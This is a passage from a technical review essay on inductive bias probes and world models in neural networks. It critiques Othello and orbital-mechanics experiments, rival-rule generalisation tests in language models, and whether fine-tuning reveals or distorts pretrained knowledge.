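- Majority Tiles asks whether the board has more black discs or more white ones.
- Board Balance asks whether Black has more discs in the top half of the board or the bottom half.
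- Edge Balance asks whether Black has more discs along the edge squares.

The table shows each network's accuracy, first without pretraining and then with it.

| Network | Majority Tiles | Board Balance | Edge Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5% → 79.2% | 80.6% → 85.6% | 81.6% → 96.4% |
| LSTM | 78.6% → 90.1% | 86.4% → 92.7% | 95.3% → 98.2% |
| Transformer | 75.4% → 95.6% | 85.5% → 96.5% | 96.7% → 99.6% |
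| Mamba | 81.6% → 93.7% | 88.8% → 93.1% | 95.2% → 98.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1% → 97.0% | 89.1% → 97.6% | 96.9% → 99.5% |

Pretraining improved all 15 results. To relate them to the probe, the researchers combined each network's scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and correlated it with accuracy across the ten networks. They report correlations of 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960 for the three tasks, without a plus or minus sign, and conclude that "models that do better on inductive bias metrics transfer better".

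The correlations recalculated from the published scores and accuracies are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. They match the printed values in size, to within rounding, but are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to transfer worse. The same calculation on the July 2025 version of the paper, which has different Othello results, gives −0.45, −0.75 and −0.54.

The untrained RNN dominates this result. Its D-IB is 0.990 because it guesses nearly at random, which makes its ratio 0.228/0.010, or about 23. The ratios of the other nine networks lie between 1.4 and 4.5. The untrained RNN is also the worst or nearly the worst network on all three tasks, so it pulls the correlations down. The correlations are still negative without it, as the table shows. The table's other rows replace the ratio with other summaries of the same scores.

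| Correlation of transfer accuracy with | Majority Tiles | Board Balance | Edge Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-IB / (1 − D-IB), all ten networks | −0.48 | −0.65 | −0.96 |
| R-IB / (1 − D-IB), without the untrained RNN | −0.55 | −0.49 | −0.43 |
| R-IB alone | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| D-IB alone | −0.69 | −0.71 | −0.69 |
| Combined score (R-IB + D-IB − 1) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

Networks that gave more consistent answers for the same board transferred better, but those that distinguished more between boards (higher D-IB) transferred worse. This is probably because pretraining improved transfer but also moved the networks away from random guessing, which lowered their D-IB. The combined score, which gives no credit for random guessing, was almost unrelated to accuracy on the first two tasks and weakly related to it on the third.

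A caption in the paper's appendix gives the ratio as R-IB / D-IB instead. This version correlates positively with accuracy (0.70, 0.73 and 0.78), but these correlations don't match the printed values. It would also be a bad summary, because it rises as a network distinguishes less between states and is infinite for a network that gives the same answer to everything.

None of these correlations is strong evidence by itself, because there are only ten networks, in five pairs that share an architecture. The negative signs remove the support the paper claims for the view that a better probe score predicts better results on new tasks, but they don't show that a good inductive bias harms transfer.

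### The transformer that transferred well and scored badly

The Othello transformer shows the clearest mismatch between the probe and transfer. Pretraining on 20 million games of Othello raised its accuracy on Majority Tiles from 75.4% to 95.6%, a larger gain than any other architecture made on this task. But its R-IB was nearly the same with and without pretraining (0.703 and 0.708), and its D-IB was lower with pretraining (0.624 against 0.843). From these scores alone, an analyst would conclude that pretraining had taught the model nothing useful about the board.

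More pretraining did not resolve the mismatch. In the July 2025 version of the paper, the transformer was trained on 7.7 million moves, or about 130,000 full games, and its top predicted move was legal 91.5% of the time. With 20 million games, that rate rose to 99.9%, but R-IB rose only from 0.668 to 0.703 and D-IB from 0.593 to 0.624. Both increases are within the uncertainty of the scores.

Part of the mismatch may come from the untrained transformer, whose high probe scores are suspect if it was counting moves. But the pretrained transformer also scored well below perfect, possibly because the two kinds of task differ.

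A network that represents a board with two discs of the wrong colour will usually still get Majority Tiles right, because the task is only to say which player has more discs. In the synthetic tasks, each board's label is a separate coin toss, so the label of one board carries no information about the label of a similar one. A network with a good but imperfect picture of the board could therefore do very well on Majority Tiles and poorly on the probe. On this reading, both results are correct, and the probe sets a stricter standard than most practical tasks do.

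The probe and the transfer tasks also differed in the amount and kind of data. The probe gave each network 100 labelled examples and tested it on openings of up to ten moves. The transfer tasks used transcripts of whole games with a label after every move, though the paper does not state how many games the networks received. With enough labels, a network can learn to extract the number of black discs even if it had no prior tendency to use it. The transfer results would then be weaker evidence of an inductive bias, since a bias matters most when data are scarce. But the untrained networks did much worse on Majority Tiles with the same labels, so pretraining must have supplied something useful.

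The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by fine-tuning on Majority Tiles with only 100 labelled positions and testing on the same openings as in the probe. If the pretrained transformer still did much better than the untrained one, the arbitrary labels of the synthetic tasks would explain the low probe scores, and the probe would be underestimating what the network had learned about the board. If the advantage disappeared, the transfer results would be due more to the amount of data, and the low probe scores would fairly describe how the network extrapolates from a few examples.

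## Choosing between two rival rules with ambiguous training data

Language researchers made the same kind of inference years before the inductive bias probe. They train a network on examples that fit two rules equally well, then test it on examples where the rules disagree. The example of the counter in the first section is a small test of this kind, because the learner's label for R, R, L showed whether it went by the final square or by the number of R's.

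Linguists call this a poverty-of-the-stimulus design. The name comes from Noam Chomsky's argument that children rarely hear the sentences that would settle certain rules of grammar, yet all arrive at the same rule, so they must be born with a bias towards it. (Others dispute that such sentences are rare.)

### Moving the main verb or the first verb

Chomsky's standard example is the English yes/no question. "Your zebra does read" becomes "Does your zebra read?", and two rules give this result. One moves the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "don't") of the main clause to the front. The other moves whichever auxiliary comes first in the sentence. The rules disagree when the subject contains a relative clause with its own auxiliary:

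- Statement: Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle.
- Moving the main auxiliary: Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?
- Moving the first auxiliary: Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?

The first rule is hierarchical because it requires knowing which words form the subject. The second is linear and depends only on word order.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks from scratch on 100,000 examples from an artificial grammar with 75 words. Each input was a statement plus a marker that meant either "copy this" or "make this a question". Statements with a relative clause in the subject appeared only with the copying marker, so every question in the training data fitted both rules. The researchers then tested the networks on turning these statements into questions. The networks often garbled the rest of the sentence, so the researchers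 scored only the first word, which shows whether the network produced "do" or "don't".

In a second task, the networks converted past-tense sentences to the present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with the subject, "zebra", but a learner that goes by the nearest noun, "yaks", writes "swim". The table gives medians over 100 copies of each network with different random seeds. The SRN is the plain recurrent network described earlier, and the GRU is a gated one similar to the LSTM. Attention lets a network use all the input words, choosing them by location alone or by both location and content.

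| Network | Main auxiliary comes first | Verb agrees with subject |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by location | 78% | 0% |
| SRN, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| LSTM, attention by content | 1% | 0% |
| Tree-structured GRU | 99% | 94% |

Two of the ordinary networks favored the hierarchical rule on the questions, but they lacked a general hierarchical bias, since both always made the verb agree with the nearest noun in the tense task. Only the tree-structured network followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks, and it had received the correct grammatical tree of every sentence. Scores also varied widely around the median. SRNs with attention by content scored from 17% to 90% on the questions, though they differed only in their random seeds.

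McCoy and colleagues also checked that the networks could learn either rule. When the training data included questions that fit only one rule, the ordinary GRU and the tree-structured one both reached 100% on the questions, whichever rule the data supported. The results on ambiguous data therefore reflect a preference, and a few clear examples might be enough to override it.

Scoring only the first word can favor a different rule than scoring the complete sentence. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) repeated the question task with small transformers, and a plain transformer preferred the hierarchical rule by its first word but the linear rule by its complete sentences. The paper also tested a transformer with one attention layer replaced by a stack, a last-in-first-out memory of the kind that parsers use for nested phrases. This transformer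 gave the complete hierarchical question an average probability of 32%, while earlier networks without parse trees typically got 0%. The transformer with the stack still preferred the linear rule in a version of the tense task.

### How much text it takes to change the preference

None of these networks was pretrained, so the results concern the biases of architectures. According to DuSell and Cotterell, earlier studies had found standard networks generalising hierarchically under only a few conditions, one of which is large-scale pretraining. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much text this takes. They pretrained 12 versions of the transformer RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and included the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

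Their test pairs a linguistic feature of a sentence with a surface feature. For example, one task pairs whether the main verb ends in "-ing" with whether the sentence contains "the". In the training data, every sentence labeled 1 has both features and every sentence labeled 0 has neither. Each test sentence has exactly one. Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gives 20 tasks.

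The score is the correlation between the network's answers and the linguistic feature on the test sentences. It is 1 if the network always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. A network that follows the linguistic feature on three quarters of the sentences in each class scores 0.5.

Before comparing preferences, the researchers checked that each network could use both features. They fine-tuned it on control tasks in which only one feature predicted the label, and tested it on sentences from new templates. Most networks did almost perfectly, including those pretrained on a million words, but two of the linguistic features required about 100 million words of pretraining. The researchers left out the results of any network that failed a control.

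On the ambiguous tasks, the networks pretrained on up to a billion words mostly relied on surface features. Only the public RoBERTa showed a linguistic bias with any regularity, and it still often relied on the surface feature. To compare how strong these preferences were, the researchers replaced a small share of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that fit only the linguistic rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of clear examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
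|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already beginning at 0% |

So a network can classify sentences by a linguistic feature long before it prefers that feature when the training data are ambiguous. Because networks learn the features early, Warstadt and colleagues conclude that most of the pretraining data goes towards learning which features matter. The preference also depends on the competing feature. Most of the networks ignored sentence length even without examples that separated the two rules, but they strongly preferred to classify by whether the sentence was in title case. A general "linguistic bias" is therefore an average over cases with quite different results.

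A bias acquired in pretraining may also be tied to the data it came from. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) pretrained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text in one of four languages. They then trained the models further on English text, after removing the sentences that show whether verbs agree with the subject or the nearest noun. The first language's text contained many such sentences for half of the models and none for the other half. The researchers then measured how often each model gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, where guessing scores 50%.

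| First language | Without revealing sentences | With revealing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The gains from a foreign language are small, and on a second, smaller benchmark the German figure went down. The most informative experiment used English as both languages but gave the same words different token numbers in the two stages, and the transfer failed. Much of what carried over was evidently attached to particular tokens, since a network with an abstract rule about subjects and verbs would have transferred more.

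### Features a model encodes and features it uses

The control tasks distinguish encoding a feature from preferring it. A model encodes a feature if the feature is recoverable from its activations or easy to teach it. It prefers the feature if it uses it to generalise even when the training data also fit another rule. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of BERT, a language model. When fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT accepts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two contain the same words, even though classifiers can recover who did what to whom from its activations with over 90% accuracy. In the training data, shared words went with the answer "follows" 90% of the time, so a model that relied on them was usually right.

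Lovering and colleagues tried to predict which feature a model would use. They measured how extractable a feature is by counting the bits needed to send its labels to someone who has the model's representations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and a classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts the next one. Sending 1,000 evenly split yes/no labels takes 1,000 bits without a classifier, but might take 100 if the classifier quickly becomes accurate. Dividing the surface feature's bits by the target feature's gives a ratio above 1 when the target is easier to extract.

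The first test of the measure used an LSTM that classified sequences of ten numbers, where the surface feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1, the ratio was 1.26, and the network stopped relying on the 2 once 0.1% of its training examples had a 2 without a 1. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of the examples contradicted the surface feature.

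They then fine-tuned five language models on 20 pairs of features, such as correct subject-verb agreement and sentence length. For each pair, they found the smallest share of contradicting examples at which the model used the target feature almost perfectly. The rank correlation between this share and the extractability ratio was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, so models needed less evidence to adopt a feature that was easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same measure to GPT-2 and found the bias named in its title.

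Lovering and colleagues let the classifier change all of the model's weights, whereas a linear probe leaves them frozen, so their result doesn't show that linear probes predict how a model generalises. Their measure is closer to Warstadt's control tasks, since it captures how fast fine-tuning picks up each feature when no other feature competes with it. They also point out that they have not shown that extractability causes a model's choice.

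Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to recognise valid strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring proper nesting. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers but were not properly nested. In some networks, attention on the training strings distinguished the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened. These networks were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the test strings.

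The researchers then removed the attention patterns by making every part of the network attend equally to all earlier symbols. Some of the networks got worse at nesting, as expected if the patterns were causing it. Others got better, so the patterns that had predicted the nesting rule had been interfering with it. In 79 transformers trained on the question task, a similar pattern predicted the hierarchical rule, but removing it changed almost nothing. A readable feature can therefore predict how a model generalises well without causing it to generalise that way.

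### How the inductive bias probe differs

A rival-rules test shows which of two named rules better fits a model's behavior on one task. The inductive bias probe measures how closely the model's inductive bias matches a single postulated state map, averaged over many arbitrary tasks.

The probe's arbitrary tasks can catch a learner that a test with ambiguous training data would miss. Suppose sequences that end on an even-numbered square have label 1, and the training sequences contain no L's. An odd number of R's then always leads to an even square, so a learner could use either the final square or the number of R's. The sequence R, R, L distinguishes the two rules because it ends on square 2 but has two R's. Now consider the counter, which treats every L as an R. It handles R, R, L like R, R, R, which ends on square 4, so it also answers 1. Swapping an L for an R always moves the final square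 by two, so the counter agrees with the square rule on every test sequence whose swapped version stays on the row. The test would wrongly credit it with tracking the square. In the probe, squares 2 and 4 get separate coin tosses, so the counter would sometimes give different answers to R, R, L and R, which end on the same square, and its R-IB would be below 1.

Both methods work poorly when a model follows a rule that nobody has proposed. Some of the one-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained followed neither rival rule on the test strings and answered by the first symbol alone. Their accuracy fell between those of the two rules, which could be mistaken for a weak preference. The researchers noticed the third rule only because they compared the networks' answers string by string. A low probe score likewise does not identify the rule that a model follows instead.

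The probe also has no equivalent of the control tasks, so a low score can mean either that a network does not encode the state or that it encodes the state but generalises by something else. The Othello transformer, which did well on Majority Tiles but poorly on the probe's 100 examples, may be the second case. To tell the two apart, researchers could adapt Warstadt's method by increasing the number of labelled examples, with new coin tosses for each dataset, and recording how many each network needs before its predictions on unseen openings follow the board. A network that encodes the board should need far fewer examples than an untrained one, even if both score badly at 100.

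## Whether fine-tuning reveals or changes what a model knows

Researchers who use the inductive bias probe score fine-tuned copies of a network. They assume that brief fine-tuning on a small dataset brings out the tendencies the network acquired in pretraining and adds little of its own. If fine-tuning instead rewrites parts of the network, a low score may reflect damage caused by fine-tuning.

Some conclusions hold even if fine-tuning changes what a model knows. Vafa, Chang and colleagues count the fine-tuning recipe as part of the foundation model, so a low score shows that this network, fine-tuned with this recipe, does not extrapolate from the state. When they draw conclusions about pretraining, for example that a transformer trained on orbits never progressed from Kepler's laws to Newton's, they need to assume that fine-tuning reveals what the model already knew.

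### Scores at different budgets

Vafa, Chang and colleagues varied how much they fine-tuned their five pretrained Othello networks. They first fixed fine-tuning at 100 steps and varied the number of labelled examples from 10 to 500. The table shows the transformer's scores and the corresponding rates of agreement under the rescaling inferred earlier.

| Labelled examples | R-IB | D-IB | Same answer for two inputs with the same board | Same answer for two inputs with different boards |
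|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.363 | 93% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.721 | 0.610 | 86% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.624 | 85% | 69% |
| 500 | 0.578 | 0.853 | 79% | 57% |

D-IB would also rise for a perfect learner, because ten examples leave most boards unlabeled and the learner gives those a default answer.

The fall in R-IB is harder to explain if the transformer uses the board, because a learner that does would give the same answer for two move sequences that reach the same board, however many examples it was fine-tuned on. With 500 examples, the transformer gave different answers for one in five such pairs. Its high R-IB at 10 examples may mostly reflect the default answer, which makes all pairs agree whether or not they share a board.

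The gap between the last two columns grows from 11 to 22 percentage points, so the board had more influence on the transformer's answers as the number of labels increased. The gap is half the combined score used earlier (R-IB + D-IB − 1). The next table gives the combined score for all five networks, and includes a second series in which the researchers kept the number of examples at 100 and varied the number of steps.

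| Network | 10 examples, 100 steps | 100 examples, 100 steps | 500 examples, 100 steps | 100 examples, 10 steps | 100 examples, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| LSTM | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Transformer | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Mamba | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The ranking depends on the budget. The RNN comes first at 100 examples and 100 steps, the setting of the main results, but fourth with 10 or 500 examples. (Each score is uncertain by roughly 0.04, so small differences mean little.)

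Longer fine-tuning lowered the combined score of every network except the RNN. The LSTM lost almost half of its score, with most of the drop between 10 and 50 steps. Early damage to the pretrained layers would produce this pattern. But a lightly fine-tuned network may also rely more on crude features such as the number of moves, which produce a high score in Othello, as explained earlier.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran these variations only on pretrained networks. Without the same runs on untrained networks, it is unclear how much of the gain from 500 examples comes from pretraining and how much from the extra labels. If the labelled examples came from the pool of 2,100 Othello inputs, 500 of them would also cover almost a quarter of the pool, and the test would depend less on extrapolation.

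### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

Fine-tuning on a new kind of answer requires a new output layer, which usually starts from random numbers. Its first predictions are bad, and the informal worry is that the resulting large corrections overwrite the pretrained layers. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that the problem remains even when every correction is vanishingly small, because the output layer and the layers below it change together.

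Their analysis concerns a network with two linear layers, and a small example shows the mechanism. An input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The pretrained layer combines them into one feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and the output layer multiplies the feature by a number v. The true answer is twice the feature, or 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂, so the pretrained layer is already perfect and the network only has to learn v = 2. The only training example is the input (1, 0), with the answer 1.2.

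- A linear probe keeps the feature frozen. It solves 0.6v = 1.2, gets v = 2, and correctly predicts 1.6 for the new input (0, 1).
- Fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes v and the weight 0.6 at the same time. It leaves the weight 0.8 alone, because x₂ is 0 in the training example. With very small steps, it ends with the first weight at 1.18 and v at 1.02. Their product is 1.2, so the network fits the training example perfectly. For (0, 1), it predicts 0.8 × 1.02 = 0.81, about half of the true answer.

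Stopping early would not help, since v rises steadily from 0 and never exceeds 1.02. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, if the pretrained features are good enough, the error on inputs outside the directions covered by the training data stays above a fixed level throughout fine-tuning. They propose training the output layer alone first and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, the first stage would bring v to 2 and the error to 0, so the second stage would change nothing.

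They tested the theory on image classifiers, using ten test sets that differ from the training images in style, region or subspecies. The table shows average accuracies.

| Method | Images like the training images | Images unlike them |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe on frozen layers | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe first, then fine-tune | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy on the unfamiliar images, compared with 67.1% for linear probes, even when the researchers used those images to choose when to stop training. Fine-tuning did better than linear probes on the two test sets that closely replicate the training images, and it could also do better when the pretrained features were of lower quality.

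It is unclear how far this applies to the inductive bias probe. The held-out inputs resemble the labelled ones, which favours fine-tuning. But Kumar and colleagues note that a very small training set may not cover even the directions in which ordinary inputs vary, and 100 examples are few for a transformer with 768 activations per layer. However, they also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning beat linear probes on all 11 image datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class, and a yes/no task with 100 examples is above that threshold, with about 50 per class.

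On the row of squares, fine-tuning can have done at most limited damage to what the pretrained LSTM knew, because that model scored far above the untrained one after the same fine-tuning.

### Reading physics off frozen layers

*The Observer Effect in World Models*, by Christian Internò and colleagues, takes the case against fine-tuning much further, arguing that inductive bias probes overwrite the knowledge they are supposed to detect. The name comes from physics, where measuring a system can disturb it. The paper's measurements of force errors in a replication of the orbital experiment were discussed earlier.

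Their alternative, PhyIP, uses a linear probe under strict conditions. They freeze the pretrained network, record its activations at one layer, and fit a single linear map, the same at every moment, from those activations to a physical quantity at the next time step. They then test the map on simulations whose parameters, such as the mass of the star, lie outside the pretraining range, and run symbolic regression on its predictions.

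#### The error bound

A mathematical argument supports the choice of a linear map. Write h for the activations, s for a physical quantity that depends smoothly on the state x, and Δs for its change over one time step. The argument assumes that the network predicts the next state by adding a displacement g(h) to the present one, with g(0) = 0. It then goes as follows:

1. Over a short step, Δs is roughly the slope of s times the change in x.
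2. The displacement g(h) is roughly Jh, where J is a fixed matrix.
3. Multiplying J by the average slope gives one matrix W that should turn h into Δs.

The mean squared error of the best W is then at most

C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + a small term that shrinks with the time step.

Here ε is the network's prediction error, Var(x) is the spread of the states, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and K measures how quickly the slope of s changes from place to place. K is large for gravity because the slope of 1/r² is −2 at a distance of 1 and −0.25 at a distance of 2, so one average slope fits neither place well. Internò and colleagues therefore include a control with a separate linear map for every time step, which avoids the K term.

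The second step of the derivation has a gap. A small ε guarantees that g(h) is close to the true displacement, but the step requires Jh to be close to it. Suppose h is a single number and g(h) = h³. The network could then predict perfectly, yet the slope of h³ at 0 is 0, so J = 0 and Jh is 0 for every h. The bound is more plausible for a layer near the output, because the network does little computation after it. The derivation also assumes that the network outputs a displacement, whereas the orbital transformer of Vafa, Chang and colleagues chooses among coordinate bins.

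Even where the bound holds, it cannot show whether a network has learned Kepler's laws or Newton's, because it depends on how accurately the network predicts, not on how it makes its predictions. A network that fits ellipses to past positions and extends them would satisfy the same inequality as one that computes forces.

#### Three simulated fluids

Internò and colleagues first tried the method on networks trained only to predict the next state of a simulated gas. The simulations were a turbulent layer of gas that cools by radiation, the outer envelope of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. The target for the linear probe was the total internal energy of the gas. The table gives the average percentage error on unfamiliar simulations, along with the results for the orbital experiment discussed below.

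| What the researchers trained on the labels | Radiative layer | Red supergiant | Supernova | Orbits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear probe on frozen activations | 36.9 | 18.2 | 140.4 | 24.5 |
| Linear map on the raw inputs | 58.5 | 88.2 | 142.1 | 65.2 |
| Separate linear probe for every time step | 22.1 | 15.4 | 93.2 | 12.1 |
| Small neural network on frozen activations | 37.2 | 19.1 | 125.5 | 22.5 |
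| Last layer only | 32.5 | 23.4 | 65.0 | 45.3 |
| All weights | 41.2 | 21.1 | 18.3 | 81.5 |

In the first two fluids, pretraining had worked reasonably well, and full fine-tuning did about as well as the frozen linear probe. In the radiative layer, the correlation with the true energy was 0.81 for full fine-tuning and 0.83 for the linear probe, and last-layer training had a lower error than the linear probe. In the supergiant, the difference in error between full fine-tuning and the linear probe was well within the uncertainty of the fine-tuned result (±6.4). These results show little sign that fine-tuning distorted valid structure in both fluids, as Internò and colleagues claim.

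In the supernova test, by contrast, all the networks predicted badly after pretraining, and no linear probe had a correlation above about 0.2 with the true energy. Full fine-tuning still reached a correlation of 0.71 and an average error of 18.3%, though with an uncertainty as large as the error. Someone who looked only at the fine-tuned network would have credited pretraining with knowledge it probably never supplied. Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the network the task from scratch. Fine-tuning a network with random weights on the same labels would have tested this, but they report no such comparison.

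Linear probes on frozen networks can also mislead. For the supergiant, a Fourier neural operator predicted the next state better than an ordinary U-Net, with an error of 0.05 compared with 0.09. But the linear probe's error was 95% on the Fourier neural operator and 26% on the U-Net. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that pretraining failed, because some architectures may store the quantity in a form that a linear map at the chosen layer can't recover.

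The success in the radiative layer is also less impressive than it sounds, because the network receives pressure as an input. Symbolic regression on the linear probe's predictions gave an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, and the true factor is 1.5. The control on raw inputs did badly partly because it had a separate weight for every field at every grid point, about 65,000 in all, whereas the linear probe used the same weights at every point and summed the results. A linear map on the raw inputs with the probe's design could have computed the current energy exactly by multiplying the pressure by 1.5.

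#### The orbital experiment again

For the orbits, Internò and colleagues pretrained a transformer of the original size and used a linear probe to read the force vector from the tenth of its 12 blocks. On 50 unfamiliar test sets, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 (±0.35) for full fine-tuning and 0.65 for training only the last layer.

Internò and colleagues then compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The weights of the first five blocks changed by less than 2%, and those of the next six by about 10%. To compare activations, they used a similarity score that is 1 when two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way. It stayed near 1 in the early blocks and fell below 0.2 in the deep ones. Among the 20% of neurons whose weights had changed most, the best correlation with the planet's speed or distance dropped by about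 0.15, while the correlation with mass did not change. They infer that fine-tuning erased the quantities that vary along an orbit, so the network could no longer express an inverse-square law.

A drop of 0.15 is only a weakening, though, and the measurement leaves out the other 80% of neurons, so the network may still have represented distance in some form after fine-tuning. The similarity score is better evidence that fine-tuning greatly changed the deep layers, but it doesn't show what the network lost.

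The linear probe also did poorly on some planets in the real solar system. Its correlation was about 0.4 for Venus, and its predictions for Uranus were off by about 70%.

The recovered law of gravity is weaker still. The simplest formula from the symbolic regression was 1/(1/r + 1.16), which rises with distance. The best-scoring one was 0.1/r² plus a sine term, which the researchers label "residual noise" without printing its contents. At 1 AU, the inverse-square part is only 0.1, while a sine can be as large as 1, so a reader cannot tell which term contributes more. The correlation of 0.91 is good evidence that the force can be read from the activations, but these formulas are little evidence that the network encodes Newton's law.

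### What else changed between the two methods

Freezing the layers was only one of the differences between the linear probe and full fine-tuning in the orbital experiment.

The linear probe and the fine-tuned network differed most in their training labels. Internò and colleagues fitted the probe on 10,000 trajectories from the pretraining distribution, with its full range of star masses. They fine-tuned the network on a reproduction of Vafa, Chang and colleagues' solar-system data, which has eight planets and one star. They tested both on unfamiliar systems. A probe fitted on the eight planets might also have failed, and a network fine-tuned on the 10,000 trajectories might have done well. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow data for pushing the network towards shortcuts, so it is hard to draw conclusions about fine-tuning itself from this result.

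Internò and colleagues also list a different learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights. Their table gives 0.001 for adaptation, whereas Vafa, Chang and colleagues searched between 0.000001 and 0.0005 for the force vectors and found that 0.0002 worked best. If Internò and colleagues used the listed value here, their corrections were five times larger, which would probably change the pretrained layers more.

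Overwriting also explains the last-layer result poorly. If this method changed only the output layer, as its name suggests, it left the rest of the network intact. Yet its correlation was 0.65, well below the linear probe's 0.91, so something other than overwriting accounts for that part of the gap. The cause could be the narrow data or the choice of layer. The researchers picked the tenth block because it did best on the 50 test sets, which slightly inflates the linear probe's score.

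None of this fixes the problem with the original experiment. If the fine-tuning data were too narrow to teach a network about gravity in general, they were also too narrow when Vafa, Chang and colleagues used them. The criticism applies less to their test of force magnitudes, which used 9,000 varied training systems, and to the 100 synthetic tasks, which covered many systems.

### Readable is not the same as used

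Even if the force can be read from the frozen activations, the network might not use it to make its forecasts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, calls this the probe causality problem.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, a method Elazar and colleagues used to remove the information a linear probe had found and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. They found that how well information could be decoded did not reliably indicate how much it mattered for the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a mismatch in both directions for image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects changed the answer even though the count was hard to decode from them. In the last layer, the count was easy to decode from those activations, but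 replacing them no longer affected the answer.

The planets may be another case. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to transformers that predict simulated orbits from up to 100 past positions. The probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues class these networks as Keplerian, meaning that they fit ellipses. The correlation of 0.91 in the replication by Internò and colleagues corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, so the force was no more readable there than in the Keplerian networks. The comparison is rough, because Internò and colleagues tested their linear probe outside the pretraining range, which is harder. A direct test would remove the force from the activations, as in amnesic probing, and check whether the forecasts of the next position get worse.

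Fitting a linear probe is also a small adaptation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a powerful probe may learn its task from the labels, and notes that some researchers therefore also count the training data a probe needs to predict well. A linear map from 768 activations to a two-part force vector has 1,538 adjustable numbers, compared with the 109 million that change in full fine-tuning, but Internò and colleagues still fitted it to 10,000 labelled trajectories. A network that needs this many labels may encode the force without preferring it, in the sense of the previous section.

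A frozen network with a linear probe meets Vafa, Chang and colleagues' definition of a foundation model, so researchers could run the inductive bias probe on it without changing the formulas. They would fit a linear map for each of the 100 synthetic tasks instead of fine-tuning a copy of the network. Many linear maps of 768 activations fit 100 labels, so the result would still show which extrapolations the network's activations favour. Freezing the network would also remove the risk of overwriting what it learned in pretraining.

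The remaining defence of the original method is that, in practice, people do fine-tune foundation models, often on small datasets. If fine-tuning destroys a network's representation of force, its users end up with a network that predicts forces badly, whatever could be read from it beforehand. This is a good reason to measure behaviour after fine-tuning, but the recipe should then be one that a competent user would choose. Training the output layer first takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and it raised accuracy on unfamiliar images by almost ten points in the tests by Kumar and colleagues. A user with labels for only eight planets would probably also look for more data.

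### A shared map that fine-tuning can miss

Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that a network with a good world model would use it if fine-tuned gently enough. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) found a case where this depended on the task.

Park trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, which appeared only as code numbers. The seven tasks included giving the distance between two cities, giving an angle, and deciding whether two line segments cross. A transformer trained on all seven arranged the cities inside its activations much like a world map, although it had never received a coordinate. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the transformer on 100,000 examples of one task that included them. He mixed in the original training data to keep the transformer from forgetting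 it.

If fine-tuning placed the new cities on the shared map, the network should have been able to use them in the other six tasks. It improved considerably on all six after fine-tuning on angles, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use the new cities only for distances.

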